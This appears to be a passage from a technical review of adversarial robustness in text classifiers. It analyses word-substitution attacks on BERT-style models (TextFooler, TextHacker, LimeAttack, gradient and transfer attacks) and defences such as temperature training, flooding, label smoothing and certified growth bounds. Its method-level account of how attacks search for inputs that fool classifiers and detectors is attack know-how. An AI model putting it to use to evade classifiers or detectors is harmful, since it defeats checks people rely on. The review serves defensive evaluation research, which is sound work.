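A similarity of 0.96 means little without a comparison to unrelated texts, which Chang and Wang did not make. The last layers of a network trained to classify can discard everything except the topic. Two unrelated football reports would then have nearly the same vector, and a high similarity after an attack would be little evidence of how well the network limits the effect of a perturbation.

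A fairer measure is how much of the distance from an unrelated text remains. If s is the similarity after the attack and u the average similarity of unrelated texts, it is

(s − u) / (1 − u).

This score is 1 if the attack changes nothing and 0 if the altered text is no closer to the original than a random one. Suppose the similarity u between unrelated news items were 0.2 in BERT and 0.9 in UniBERT. BERT would score (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.71 and UniBERT (0.96 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.60, so BERT would be the more stable network on these invented values.

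The comparison should include pairs of unrelated texts, both from the same class and from different classes. If only same-class pairs score as nearly identical, the network has separated the classes, which is the purpose of the multi-margin loss. If pairs from different classes also score as nearly identical, the similarity measure is too coarse to show anything about an attack.

### What each explanation predicts

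Several tests could show whether UniBERT resists attacks or only misleads their search for adversarial examples. The table gives the expected results on Yelp, where UniBERT kept 75.9% accuracy under TextFooler and BERT kept 2.9%.

| Test | If the gains are mostly an illusion | If they are mostly real |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with logits divided by 0.084 | BERT's accuracy rises to near UniBERT's | BERT stays far below UniBERT |
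| Finer sweep of ε | Robustness starts to rise sharply near ε = 17 | Nothing special happens at 17 |
| Fitted temperature | UniBERT falls towards BERT's 2.9% | UniBERT stays near 76% |
| Logit gap as the attack score | UniBERT falls towards BERT's 2.9% | UniBERT stays near 76% |
| Hard-label search | Similar success against both models | Much less success against UniBERT |
| Gradient-based search | UniBERT's accuracy is close to BERT's | UniBERT's accuracy is much higher |
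| Texts made to fool another model | They often fool UniBERT where its own attack failed | They rarely do |
| Exhaustive search on short texts | Many surviving texts fall to two or three swaps | Few do |

UniBERT's gain could well be partly real and partly an illusion. For example, if a fitted temperature lowered UniBERT's accuracy to 40%, about half of the gain would be an illusion, but UniBERT would still beat BERT by a wide margin.

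### Temperature and the logit gap

Dividing BERT's logits by 0.084 widens its average gap from 8.6 to 102 without changing any predictions. Attacking this copy would show how much a gap of UniBERT's size raises post-attack accuracy on its own. The test needs only an ordinary BERT trained on Yelp, so it can be run without access to UniBERT.

A finer sweep of the margin parameter than Chang's could show whether rounding is responsible for the rise in post-attack accuracy. If saturation is the cause, the rise should begin soon after ε passes 17, when the score first becomes flat for the original texts. At ε = 20, a swap has to close only a sixth of the gap before the score changes, but at ε = 50 it has to close two thirds. Repeating the attacks with double-precision probabilities should also move the start of the rise to about 37, which would not happen if the robustness were real.

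Fitting a temperature fixes the score directly. UniBERT is right on 93.3% of clean reviews. If its wrong predictions have gaps about as wide as its correct ones, the best temperature makes the average confidence 0.933. That confidence corresponds to a gap of 2.6, so the temperature would be about 102/2.6 = 39. If the wrong predictions are less confident, the temperature would be lower. Each swap then changes the score by a measurable amount, as it did for the overconfident classifiers that Raina and colleagues tested.

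An attacker who has the logits can skip fitting a temperature and rank altered texts by the logit gap. On Yelp, TextFooler would make the same choices with either method. On AG News, the gap has the advantage of always being measured against the closest rival class. PWWS still needs a fitted temperature because it applies a softmax to the words' saliencies, which would put nearly all the weight on one word if the saliencies were tens of logits.

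The tanh function could make both repairs fail. In single precision, tanh returns exactly 1 for any input above about 9. If UniBERT's training has pushed most of the 768 values that far, a swap will hardly change the logits unless it is large enough to move several values back. The logits are not completely flat, since the gap between them varies across reviews with a standard deviation of about 3. An attacker with the network's weights could avoid the problem by scoring texts on the values before tanh. High accuracy after a temperature fit should therefore be checked with searches that use no scores.

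### Searching with labels only

Flat scores cannot hinder a hard-label attack, because it doesn't use scores. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents one such attack. Like SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, it first replaces many words until the label flips, then works back towards the original text. In this second stage, it restores words or tries other synonyms, and accepts a change only if the label stays wrong.

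TextHacker decides which words to restore using a table of weights for every position and synonym. Suppose the altered review has "stirred" in place of "moved", and the attack tries "touched" instead. If the label is still wrong, "touched" gains 0.5 and "stirred" loses 1. The total for that position falls, so the attack becomes more likely to restore or change the word there. If the label becomes correct again, "touched" loses 0.5, "stirred" gains 1, and the attack treats the position as important. The attack also keeps four altered texts at a time and mixes pairs of them to escape dead ends.

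With 2,000 queries per text, TextHacker succeeded against BERT on 63.2% of the texts from both Yelp and AG News. Two score-based attacks with the same query limit, a genetic algorithm and a particle-swarm search, succeeded on between 37% and 48%. So an attack can be effective without using scores. TextHacker changed 6.7% of the words on Yelp, or about nine words in a review of average length. A greedy search cannot assemble a combination of that many changes when every score is 0.

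These success rates are not directly comparable with TextFooler's, because Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than a quarter of the words. Testing UniBERT with TextHacker would require running the attack on BERT under the same rules. If UniBERT is robust, random synonyms should often fail to flip its label even when they replace most of the text, so the attack would often not reach its second stage.

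*LimeAttack*, by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, describes a newer hard-label attack that works outwards from the original text. They observe that deleting one word hardly ever changes the predicted label, so an attack that uses only labels cannot rank words as TextFooler does. Their attack instead masks random sets of words, records the label for each version, and fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words remain. It ranks the words by the model's coefficients, then tries synonyms in a beam search. At each step the search keeps ten altered texts, some chosen as the most similar to the original, some as the least similar, and some at random.

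Zhu and colleagues limited LimeAttack to 100 queries per text and to changing 10% of the words. LimeAttack suits an attacker who has to pay for each query, but it would be a less reliable test of UniBERT than TextHacker. If masking words never changes the label, LimeAttack's linear model has nothing to learn from, and the attack again has no signal to guide it.

### Searching with gradients

An attacker who has the weights can follow the gradient of the logits and skip the classifier's final softmax. Text can't be changed in small steps, so Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimise probabilities over tokens instead. For each position in the text, their attack stores a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The classifier receives a mixture of token vectors weighted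 by these probabilities, so the attack can adjust the scores by gradient descent. Random noise in the scores keeps each mixture close to the vector of a single token.

The attack minimises

max(correct logit − highest other logit + κ, 0)

plus penalties for unnatural wording and for changes in meaning. The constant κ makes it continue a little way past the decision boundary. This loss keeps its slope however wide the gap is, whereas cross-entropy on UniBERT's probabilities would give a gradient of practically zero. After 100 steps, the attack draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and submits them until the label flips. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp and from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News.

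Running Guo and colleagues' attack on UniBERT would require new settings, because they tuned its penalties for logits of ordinary size. If UniBERT's logits change twelve times as fast, the penalties would have little effect, and the attack would produce texts with a different meaning. The attack already allows some doubtful edits. In one sentence pair, it changed "loops of worry" to "loops of hell", after which the classifier, arguably correctly, no longer predicted that the first sentence entailed the second. If tanh is saturated, the gradient may also vanish before it reaches the words, so a failed attack would be weak evidence of robustness.

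### Transferred texts and exhaustive search

A transfer attack doesn't need UniBERT's scores, because the attacker finds the adversarial texts with another model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for each task and optimised their token probabilities on it. They then drew up to 1,000 texts from those probabilities and submitted them to BERT until one changed the predicted label. BERT's accuracy fell to 2.6% on Yelp and 8.8% on AG News, slightly lower than under TextFooler in the same test, although the attack used only BERT's labels. Texts drawn from the same probabilities also reduced accuracy on AG News to 7.5% for ALBERT and 10.7% for RoBERTa.

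Submitting many texts per example makes this test much harder than the one Raina and colleagues used, which submitted a single transferred text per example. If UniBERT's accuracy fell to 20%, the attacks run directly on UniBERT must have missed many adversarial texts. High accuracy would be harder to interpret, because UniBERT was pretrained separately and may have different weaknesses from GPT-2.

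Exhaustive search leaves no such doubt, but it is feasible only for short texts. An AG News item with ten replaceable words and ten permitted synonyms for each has 100 versions with one swap, 4,500 with two and 120,000 with three. Checking all single and double swaps on 1,000 such items takes 4.6 million runs of the classifier, about a tenth of the number needed to attack the AG News training set once with TextFooler. The most informative items are those on which TextFooler failed. If many of them have an adversarial version with two swaps but none with one, the greedy search failed because it could not detect partial progress.

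## Training changes without attacks: high temperature, flooding and label smoothing

Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature to classifiers trained with a loss that treats confidence almost as UniBERT's does, so their results indicate how much robustness such a loss can really add. Flooding and label smoothing also change the loss, but they have the opposite effect of holding confidence down. All three methods avoid attacks during training and take little more time than ordinary fine-tuning.

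### High-temperature training

Lowering the temperature after training only hides adversarial texts. Raina and colleagues reasoned that a high temperature during training might teach the weights to produce a wide logit gap, which an attacker can't remove by rescaling the logits. They divided the logits by 200 before computing the cross-entropy loss. This shrinks a gap of 5 to 0.025, so the network has to push the logits much further apart to lower the loss.

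The temperature T also changes which texts influence training. With two classes and a logit gap g, a text's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 / (1 + exp(g/T)). Under the multi-margin loss, this influence is constant until the gap reaches the margin.

| Logit gap of a training text | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 200 | Multi-margin loss, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (misclassified) | 0.993 | 0.506 | 1 |
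| 5 | 0.007 | 0.494 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.438 | 1 |
| 200 | Practically 0 | 0.269 | 0 |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, a text with a gap of 5 has almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 200, it affects training nearly as much as a misclassified text, and continues to do so long after the model classifies it correctly. High-temperature training therefore resembles a smooth version of UniBERT's loss without a fixed margin.

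Raina and colleagues tested high-temperature training with DeBERTa on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. They rescaled the gradients to length 1 in every experiment because this limited the loss of clean accuracy at high temperatures. The rescaling makes classifiers extremely confident, so they fitted a temperature to each classifier before attacking it.

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | After BAE | After TextFooler | After PWWS | After DeepWordBug |
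|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 87.6% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |

If the high temperature had only multiplied the logits by a constant, the fitted temperature would have cancelled it and accuracy under TextFooler would have stayed at 18.8%. The increase suggests that the logit gap grew relative to the effect of a typical word swap, which a real margin requires. The effect is modest, though, since 31% of the reviews that the classifier labels correctly are still labelled correctly under TextFooler, compared with 21% before. The result also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

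UniBERT's multi-margin loss without orthogonal weights raised accuracy under TextFooler on Yelp by 52 points, in a test without a fitted temperature. The datasets and models differ, but the 8-point gain from a similar loss is reason to suspect that much of the 52-point gain would disappear if a temperature were fitted.

Raina and colleagues also varied the training temperature. Robustness peaked at similar temperatures for all four attacks, and accuracy fell at extremely high temperatures. They suggest that the probabilities become too smooth for the network to learn from. As T grows, every text's pull approaches one half, and the loss is approximately ln 2 − g/(2T). A larger average gap then lowers the loss, whether it comes from correcting a mistake or from widening a gap that was already wide. They recommend choosing the temperature by testing a range of values against one attack, so tuning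 requires an attack even though training doesn't, as with UniBERT's ε.

### Flooding

Ordinary training can bring the loss on the training texts close to zero. Flooding, a technique from 2020 against overfitting, prevents this. If L is the average loss on a batch of texts and b is a chosen positive number, the flood level, training minimises

|L − b| + b.

Suppose b is 0.05. A batch with a loss of 0.20 keeps that loss under this formula, so the network takes a normal training step. A batch with a loss of 0.02 now has a loss of 0.08, which falls only if L rises, so the network takes a step in the opposite direction. The training loss therefore hovers around 0.05.

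For two classes, a loss of 0.05 on every text corresponds to a logit gap of about 3. But flooding restricts only the average loss, so it limits overconfidence only loosely. In a batch of 32 texts, one text with a loss of 1.6 keeps the average at 0.05 even if the other 31 have very large gaps.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Flooding-X* that flooding makes BERT more robust by leading it to a flatter region of the loss. When a step up follows a step down, the two nearly cancel, leaving approximately a step of size η²/2 that reduces ‖G‖², where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient. This moves the network towards weights where the loss changes slowly. The argument concerns changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the word vectors and found that the loss rose most slowly in the flooded model. This test is closer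 to an attack, but an attacker looks for the most damaging word swap instead of adding random noise.

Flooding is sensitive to b. On SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences, a slight change in b could greatly change accuracy under TextFooler. Developers normally try values in steps of 0.01. Flooding-X narrows the search by finding the point where the network starts to overfit and setting b to the training loss just before it.

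To find this point, the method measures how well the gradients of different batches agree. If two groups of texts have gradients G₁ and G₂, a small training step on the first group changes the loss on the second by about

−η · G₁ · G₂.

When the product G₁ · G₂ is positive, the step helps both groups. Flooding-X divides each batch by class, takes the cosine between the gradients of different classes in different batches, and averages over all pairs of batches in part of a pass through the data. A negative average means that learning from some batches now makes the model worse on others. Liu and colleagues contradict themselves on the direction of the change. Their discussion of the results places overfitting where the average turns from negative to positive, but the formula supports placing it where the average turns from positive to negative.

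They compared the method with several forms of adversarial training, including PGD, which perturbs the word vectors. The BERT-Attack attack replaces words with substitutes that BERT predicts.

| BERT classifier | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | After TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, ordinary | 94.9% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 42.7% |
| AG News, PGD | 94.8% | 37.2% | 32.8% | 58.2% |
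| AG News, Flooding-X | 94.9% | 42.4% | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| SST-2, ordinary | 92.7% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 41.3% |
| SST-2, PGD | 92.8% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 43.7% |
| SST-2, Flooding-X | 93.1% | 34.9% | 27.7% | 51.7% |

One pass through SST-2 took 272 seconds with flooding, compared with 260 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1,305 for PGD. These times do not seem to include the search for b. On a larger task that pairs questions with sentences, PGD did slightly better than Flooding-X against TextFooler but took more than four times as long.

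### Label smoothing

Cross-entropy normally compares the classifier's probabilities with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing takes a share α from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target = (1 − α) · y + α/K,

where y is the original target for each class. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, used α = 0.45. With two classes, the targets become 0.775 and 0.225. On AG News, with four classes, they become 0.6625 for the correct topic and 0.1125 for each of the others.

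The loss is lowest when the probabilities match these targets, which happens at a logit gap of ln(0.775/0.225) = 1.24 for two classes and 1.77 for AG News. A wider gap raises the loss. The gap that minimises the label smoothing loss is about one-eightieth of UniBERT's. A narrow gap can still be hard to close if word swaps change the logits only slightly, because the difficulty depends only on the ratio of the gap to that change.

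Yang and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler, BAE and two gradient-based attacks, SemAttack and one by Guo and colleagues. SemAttack optimises changes to the word vectors, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does for images, while Guo and colleagues' attack optimises token probabilities. The post-attack accuracies below are converted from the published success rates, with ordinary training first and label smoothing second.

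| Attack on BERT | AG News | Yelp | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 11.1% → 21.3% | 0.7% → 6.9% | 3.3% → 10.2% | 3.1% → 3.4% |
| BAE | 23.9% → 35.2% | 43.6% → 53.6% | 39.4% → 42.9% | 22.4% → 22.5% |
| SemAttack | 44.9% → 65.8% | 6.3% → 62.4% | 12.5% → 42.3% | 0.8% → 7.2% |
| Guo and colleagues' attack | 1.3% → 29.5% | 0.1% → 12.4% | 1.5% → 15.7% | 3.5% → 12.3% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point in the tests with the first three attacks. Raising α above 0.45 did not improve robustness further. Under TextFooler, an α of 0.1 gave most of the gain on AG News but less than a third of it on Yelp and SST-2. A variant called adversarial label smoothing, which gives the whole share α to the class with the lowest predicted probability, performed about as well on AG News.

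The gains under TextFooler on Yelp and SST-2 can't come from rounding, because probabilities near 0.775 are far from 1. With two classes, TextFooler also makes the same choices at any temperature that avoids rounding, so fitting a temperature would barely change these results. The AG News results are less clear, because smoothing brings the four class probabilities closer together, which can misdirect the search as a high temperature does.

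The much larger gains under the gradient-based attacks are less trustworthy. On Yelp, the smoothed classifier kept 62% accuracy under SemAttack but only 7% under TextFooler, so most of the reviews it classified correctly under SemAttack have adversarial versions that SemAttack failed to find. One likely reason is that both gradient-based attacks weigh misclassification against the size or naturalness of the change, and smaller logits shift the balance towards leaving the text unchanged. Multiplying the logits by a constant before the attack would test this explanation.

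Yang and colleagues also report that label smoothing makes the classifier less confident in its errors. On successful TextFooler examples from SST-2, average confidence fell from 78% to 64%. Some of this drop is expected, because the training target for the predicted class is only 77.5%.

### A benchmark without calibration

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested all three methods alongside adversarial training, with a temperature of 10 instead of 200. Their models included BGE-M3, a newer encoder with 567 million parameters that represents whole texts as vectors. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler.

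| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 12.7% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| High temperature (10) | 41.6% | 45.6% | 55.0% | 46.0% |

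High-temperature training appears to beat the other methods easily, but Wang and Lin used TextAttack's default settings and do not report fitting a temperature. An ordinary DeBERTa classifier has an average confidence of about 97%, which corresponds to a gap of 3.5 between its logits. A classifier trained with logits divided by 10 needs a gap of 35 to reach the same confidence. Once the division is removed, that gap is about twice the size at which softmax saturates, so for most texts the scores would stay flat as TextFooler changes words.

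On Rotten Tomatoes, high-temperature training raised the accuracy of Wang and Lin's DeBERTa classifier under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 38 points, compared with 8 points in Raina and colleagues' calibrated test. The comparison is rough because the studies used different versions of DeBERTa and different temperatures. But Raina and colleagues tested a range of temperatures and would probably have found a setting that was really so much better. Most of the 38-point gain is therefore probably illusory. Label smoothing gained 7.5 points on the same reviews, about as much as high-temperature training did after calibration.

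Wang and Lin also propose a variant that raises the temperature when the model is uncertain, using

T = 10 + 0.5 · H,

where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes, H is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change is unlikely to explain the variant's reported advantage, which reached 4 points in one test and may be due to random variation between training runs.

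Wang and Lin could not reproduce the original gains of Flooding-X. They cite a 2023 study by Zhu and Rao that also found flooding ineffective, and argue that keeping the loss above a threshold, b, stops the model from learning detailed decision boundaries. The length of training may also matter. Liu and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data and saw robustness rise steeply from the seventh, whereas Wang and Lin stopped after four. Flooding has no effect until the loss falls to b, so a short run may end before it can help. Even if training length explains the different results, a developer could not rely on flooding under ordinary training settings.

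No published work seems to have tested flooding or label smoothing with a fitted temperature or an attack designed for the defence. Fitting the temperature matters more for flooding, because flooding limits only the average loss, so the model may still saturate on individual texts, and because Liu and colleagues did not report the model's confidence.

### Cost and accuracy compared with adversarial training

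Raina and colleagues used the same model, dataset and attacks throughout, so their calibrated results allow a fairer comparison with adversarial training. FreeLB perturbs word vectors like PGD but uses the gradients from every step to update the weights. Training times are multiples of the time ordinary fine-tuning takes, and come from Wang and Lin's measurements for RoBERTa on SST-2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | TextFooler, high temperature added | Training time |
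|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 1 |
| PGD | 88.2% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 24.6% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% | 25.2% | 2.6 |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 27.4% | – |
| DeepWordBug examples | 87.1% | 22.4% | 26.0% | 26.9% | – |

High-temperature training took 1.1 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and did better under TextFooler and PWWS than any of the four forms of adversarial training. Only training on DeepWordBug examples beat it against any attack, and only against DeepWordBug itself. Raina and colleagues call the approaches complementary, because adding the high temperature to adversarial training always improved robustness to attacks the model had not trained on. But adding adversarial training to the high temperature changed accuracy under TextFooler by between −2.3 and +0.5 points and did not improve accuracy under PWWS. A developer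 who already uses a high temperature therefore gains little from the extra computation of adversarial training, at least on these reviews.

Short film reviews may be an unfavourable test for adversarial training. In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), PGD training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 14.2% to 30.4% on AG News but lowered it from 11.8% to 10.9% on SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews. Their own method, which perturbs the weights as well as the word vectors during training, reached 31% on both datasets. They did not calibrate the models by fitting a temperature, although Raina and colleagues found that calibration barely affected ordinary adversarial training without rescaled gradients.

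Training on real altered texts shows a similar difference between tasks. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* describes how A2T makes this training fast enough to be practical. A2T ranks all the words of a text with one gradient calculation instead of deleting each word in turn, and checks sentence similarity with a smaller network than TextFooler does. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 long IMDB film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. It also creates adversarial versions of only 20% of the training texts per pass, which produced a more robust model than larger shares did.

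Training with A2T still takes far longer than training with a changed loss. With 20,000 IMDB training reviews, each adversarial pass needs 4,000 altered texts. Even if every attack succeeded, generating them would take about 24,000 seconds, or almost seven hours, at the measured speed. Liu and colleagues needed 1,059 seconds for an ordinary pass through 25,000 IMDB reviews on their own hardware.

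For BERT, A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB, but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on Rotten Tomatoes. On Yelp the rate rose from 55.9% to 57.9%. Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on all three datasets. The gain looked much larger in a static test on IMDB, where the A2T-trained model correctly classified 94% of the texts that TextFooler had used to fool ordinary BERT, but a new search against the trained model still succeeded on two thirds of the reviews.

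### Newer encoders and language models

Larger and more recent encoders are still vulnerable to attack. BGE-M3 has five times as many parameters as BERT, yet without a defence both scored 6.6% under TextFooler on SST-2. The ModernBERT detector had already gone through adversarial training when it caught only 53% of machine-written texts after mixed word-level changes. *Modeling the Attack* reports that paraphrasing whole sentences lowered the detection rate to 51%. The study did not test high-temperature training, flooding or label smoothing.

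Evidence is also missing for generative language models used as classifiers. Wang and Lin left them out because the models they prompted, such as the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, were less accurate on clean texts than fine-tuned encoders. That reason was already weak for larger models, since their comparison lists GPT-3.5 at 98% on SST-2 with five examples in the prompt, above DeBERTa's 95.2%. Developers can also fine-tune an open-weight language model with any of the three losses, so researchers could use the same calibrated attacks to test whether the small gains appear there too.

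## Growth bounds and edit-distance certificates for text

The post-attack accuracies measured for flooding, label smoothing and the other losses that add little computation depend on how well the attack searched. A certificate, such as the guaranteed distance around an image, holds whichever attack is used. Image certificates cover perturbations up to a given length, but text needs a different measure of change. Recent methods use either the distance from a word's vector to those of its synonyms or the number of characters an attacker edits.

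### Bounding the influence of each coordinate

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, describe a network's sensitivity with a growth bound matrix M. The entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast output i can change with input coordinate j, whatever the input. If a word swap turns the input x into x′, output i therefore moves by at most

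|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|.

A Lipschitz constant is a single number for all directions, whereas M can show that an output reacts strongly to one coordinate and hardly at all to another. Bouri and Saoud also state that the largest entry of M is a Lipschitz constant of the network. This is wrong for the distance they use, which is the largest change in any coordinate. For example, the function a + b has growth bounds of 1 and 1, but raising both a and b by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.2. The mistake does not affect the inequality above, because that inequality adds up the coordinates.

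They derive M for three architectures. A convolutional network slides filters over a few neighbouring words at a time and keeps each filter's strongest response. Its bound for each coordinate is the largest filter weight that can multiply that coordinate. S4 is a recurrent model whose update is linear, so its derivatives are constant and M is exact. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, passes a memory from word to word through nonlinear gates. Its bound requires each gate's steepest slope over the permitted range of inputs.

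Training minimises

(1 − β) · cross-entropy + β · Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

where β sets the balance between accuracy and low sensitivity. No attack is involved, and M comes straight from the weights or from a short calculation with them. On IMDB film reviews, one pass through the training data took 25 seconds for an LSTM that reads in both directions (a BiLSTM). Interval bound propagation, an older certified method, took 4 minutes 53 seconds. For the convolutional network the times were 2 and 5 seconds.

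### From a list of synonyms to a certificate

An attacker may replace any number of words in the text. Each replacement must be one of the original word's eight nearest neighbours among the GloVe word vectors and lie within a distance of 0.5. GloVe is a published set of vectors learned from which words occur together.

Suppose that the word vectors have two coordinates, and that the growth bounds for the logit gap are 2 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second. If "great" is at (0.30, 0.10), replacing it with "fine" at (0.35, −0.05) changes the gap by at most 2 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.7, and replacing it with "grand" at (0.10, 0.20) changes the gap by at most 2 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.8. If a review contains three words that each have two substitutes and can each change the gap by at most 0.8, and no other word has substitutes, the gap can fall by at most 2.4. A review with a gap of 2.6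 is then certified against all 26 altered versions without running the classifier on any of them.

Interval bound propagation instead encloses the word and its substitutes in a box, then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that every number in the network can take. The box around "great" runs from 0.10 to 0.35 in the first coordinate and from −0.05 to 0.20 in the second, so it includes the point (0.10, −0.05), which matches no word. With the same growth bounds, moving one word to such a point could lower the gap by 1.0, and moving three could lower it by 3.0. The review would then lose its certificate because of points that no actual text can produce.

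### Certified in name

| Convolutional network | Clean accuracy | After PWWS | After genetic attack | After particle-swarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| IMDB, interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| IMDB, growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, ordinary | 72.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Yahoo! Answers, interval bounds | 63.1% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
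| Yahoo! Answers, growth bounds | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |

Yahoo! Answers contains questions on ten topics. Growth-bound training kept clean accuracy level with the ordinary network's on both tasks, while interval bounds lowered it by 8 to 10 points. The BiLSTM results are similar. Growth-bound training did less well on S4, with 49.4% accuracy after PWWS and 42.6% after the particle-swarm attack.

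The 84.3% on IMDB that Bouri and Saoud describe as certified robust accuracy is the accuracy under one particular attack. They measure only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so their evaluation does not show for what share of reviews the inequality rules out a change of label. That share could be far lower, because a worst-case bound usually exceeds the change that any real synonym causes.

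A high certified accuracy is doubtful for three reasons. First, M covers the network only up to its features, before the last layer turns them into logits. Dividing the features by ten and multiplying the last layer by ten would lower the penalty tenfold but leave every prediction and adversarial example the same. Second, the matrix for an LSTM describes a single step from one word to the next. A certificate for a whole review has to apply the bound at every word and track the memory as well, and any overestimate can grow with each step. Third, training reduced the sum of M's entries in the BiLSTM only from 96.5 to 45.3, yet accuracy after PWWS rose from 0.2% to 76.8%. Either the network's real sensitivity fell much more than its bound did, or something else hindered the attack.

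In the most striking result, which uses BERT, a model with growth bounds had an accuracy of 92.1% on 500 clean IMDB reviews and 90.6% after TextFooler, twice the 45.3% listed for FreeLB++. But BERT only produces the word vectors, and a BiLSTM or convolutional network classifies the review from them. M covers only that second network. Replacing one word also changes BERT's vectors for all the other words, and the method doesn't limit how much.

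### Adding curvature

A successor appeared in June 2026. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. These bounds form a three-dimensional array T, and training adds the sum of its entries to the loss. For a perturbation δ = x′ − x, their certificate is

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

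This is looser than the earlier certificate, although they call it tighter. The first sum is already a valid limit for perturbations of any size, and the second can only add to it.

Adding a curvature term would tighten the bound if the first term used the slope at the input instead of the steepest slope anywhere. For example, tanh has a maximum slope of 1 and a maximum curvature of 0.77, but its slope at x = 2 is only 0.071. If x changes by 0.1 from there, the output changes by at most 0.008. The original bound on that change is 0.1, and adding the curvature term raises it to 0.104. Using the local slope with the curvature term lowers it to 0.011. This version would suit an LSTM but would fail for the paper's convolutional network, which keeps only the strongest response, so the slope jumps whenever the strongest response moves to a different position in the text.

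The reported gains come largely from a change in how accuracy is counted. Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly, so their figures exclude texts it gets wrong without an attack. The figures they copied for growth bounds come from randomly sampled texts. Multiplying Bouri and colleagues' own figures by clean accuracy makes the two sets comparable.

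| After particle-swarm attack | S-GBT clean accuracy | S-GBT, as published | S-GBT, all texts | Growth bounds, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

After conversion, the headline result on Yahoo! Answers, reported as a certified accuracy of 90.7% and a lead of 23.4 points, becomes a deficit of 10 points. This figure, too, is not a certified accuracy. S-GBT is also behind under PWWS and the genetic attack in all four settings. The published figures are also inconsistent. For PWWS on IMDB, the results table gives 86.1% for the BiLSTM and 80.3% for the convolutional network, while the discussion of the best settings gives 82.0% and 86.1%.

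The array T is also large. With 300-dimensional word vectors and 64 hidden units, one LSTM step has 428 inputs, so M has about 27,000 entries and T has 11.7 million. For linear or piecewise linear networks, such as S4 or a convolutional network with ReLU, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the extra term has no effect.

### Counting character edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) compute certified accuracy in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. Most of TextBugger's typos take one edit, but swapping two neighbouring letters takes two. Replacing "superb" with "terrific" takes eight.

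Inserting a character shifts all the later ones, so comparing two texts position by position would make a small edit look large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead align the two sequences of vectors, then add the distances between paired vectors to the norms of unpaired ones. The distance between the sequences is the smallest such sum over all alignments. Under this distance, each layer of a convolutional network has a Lipschitz constant, and the product of these constants bounds how much one edit can change the logit gap.

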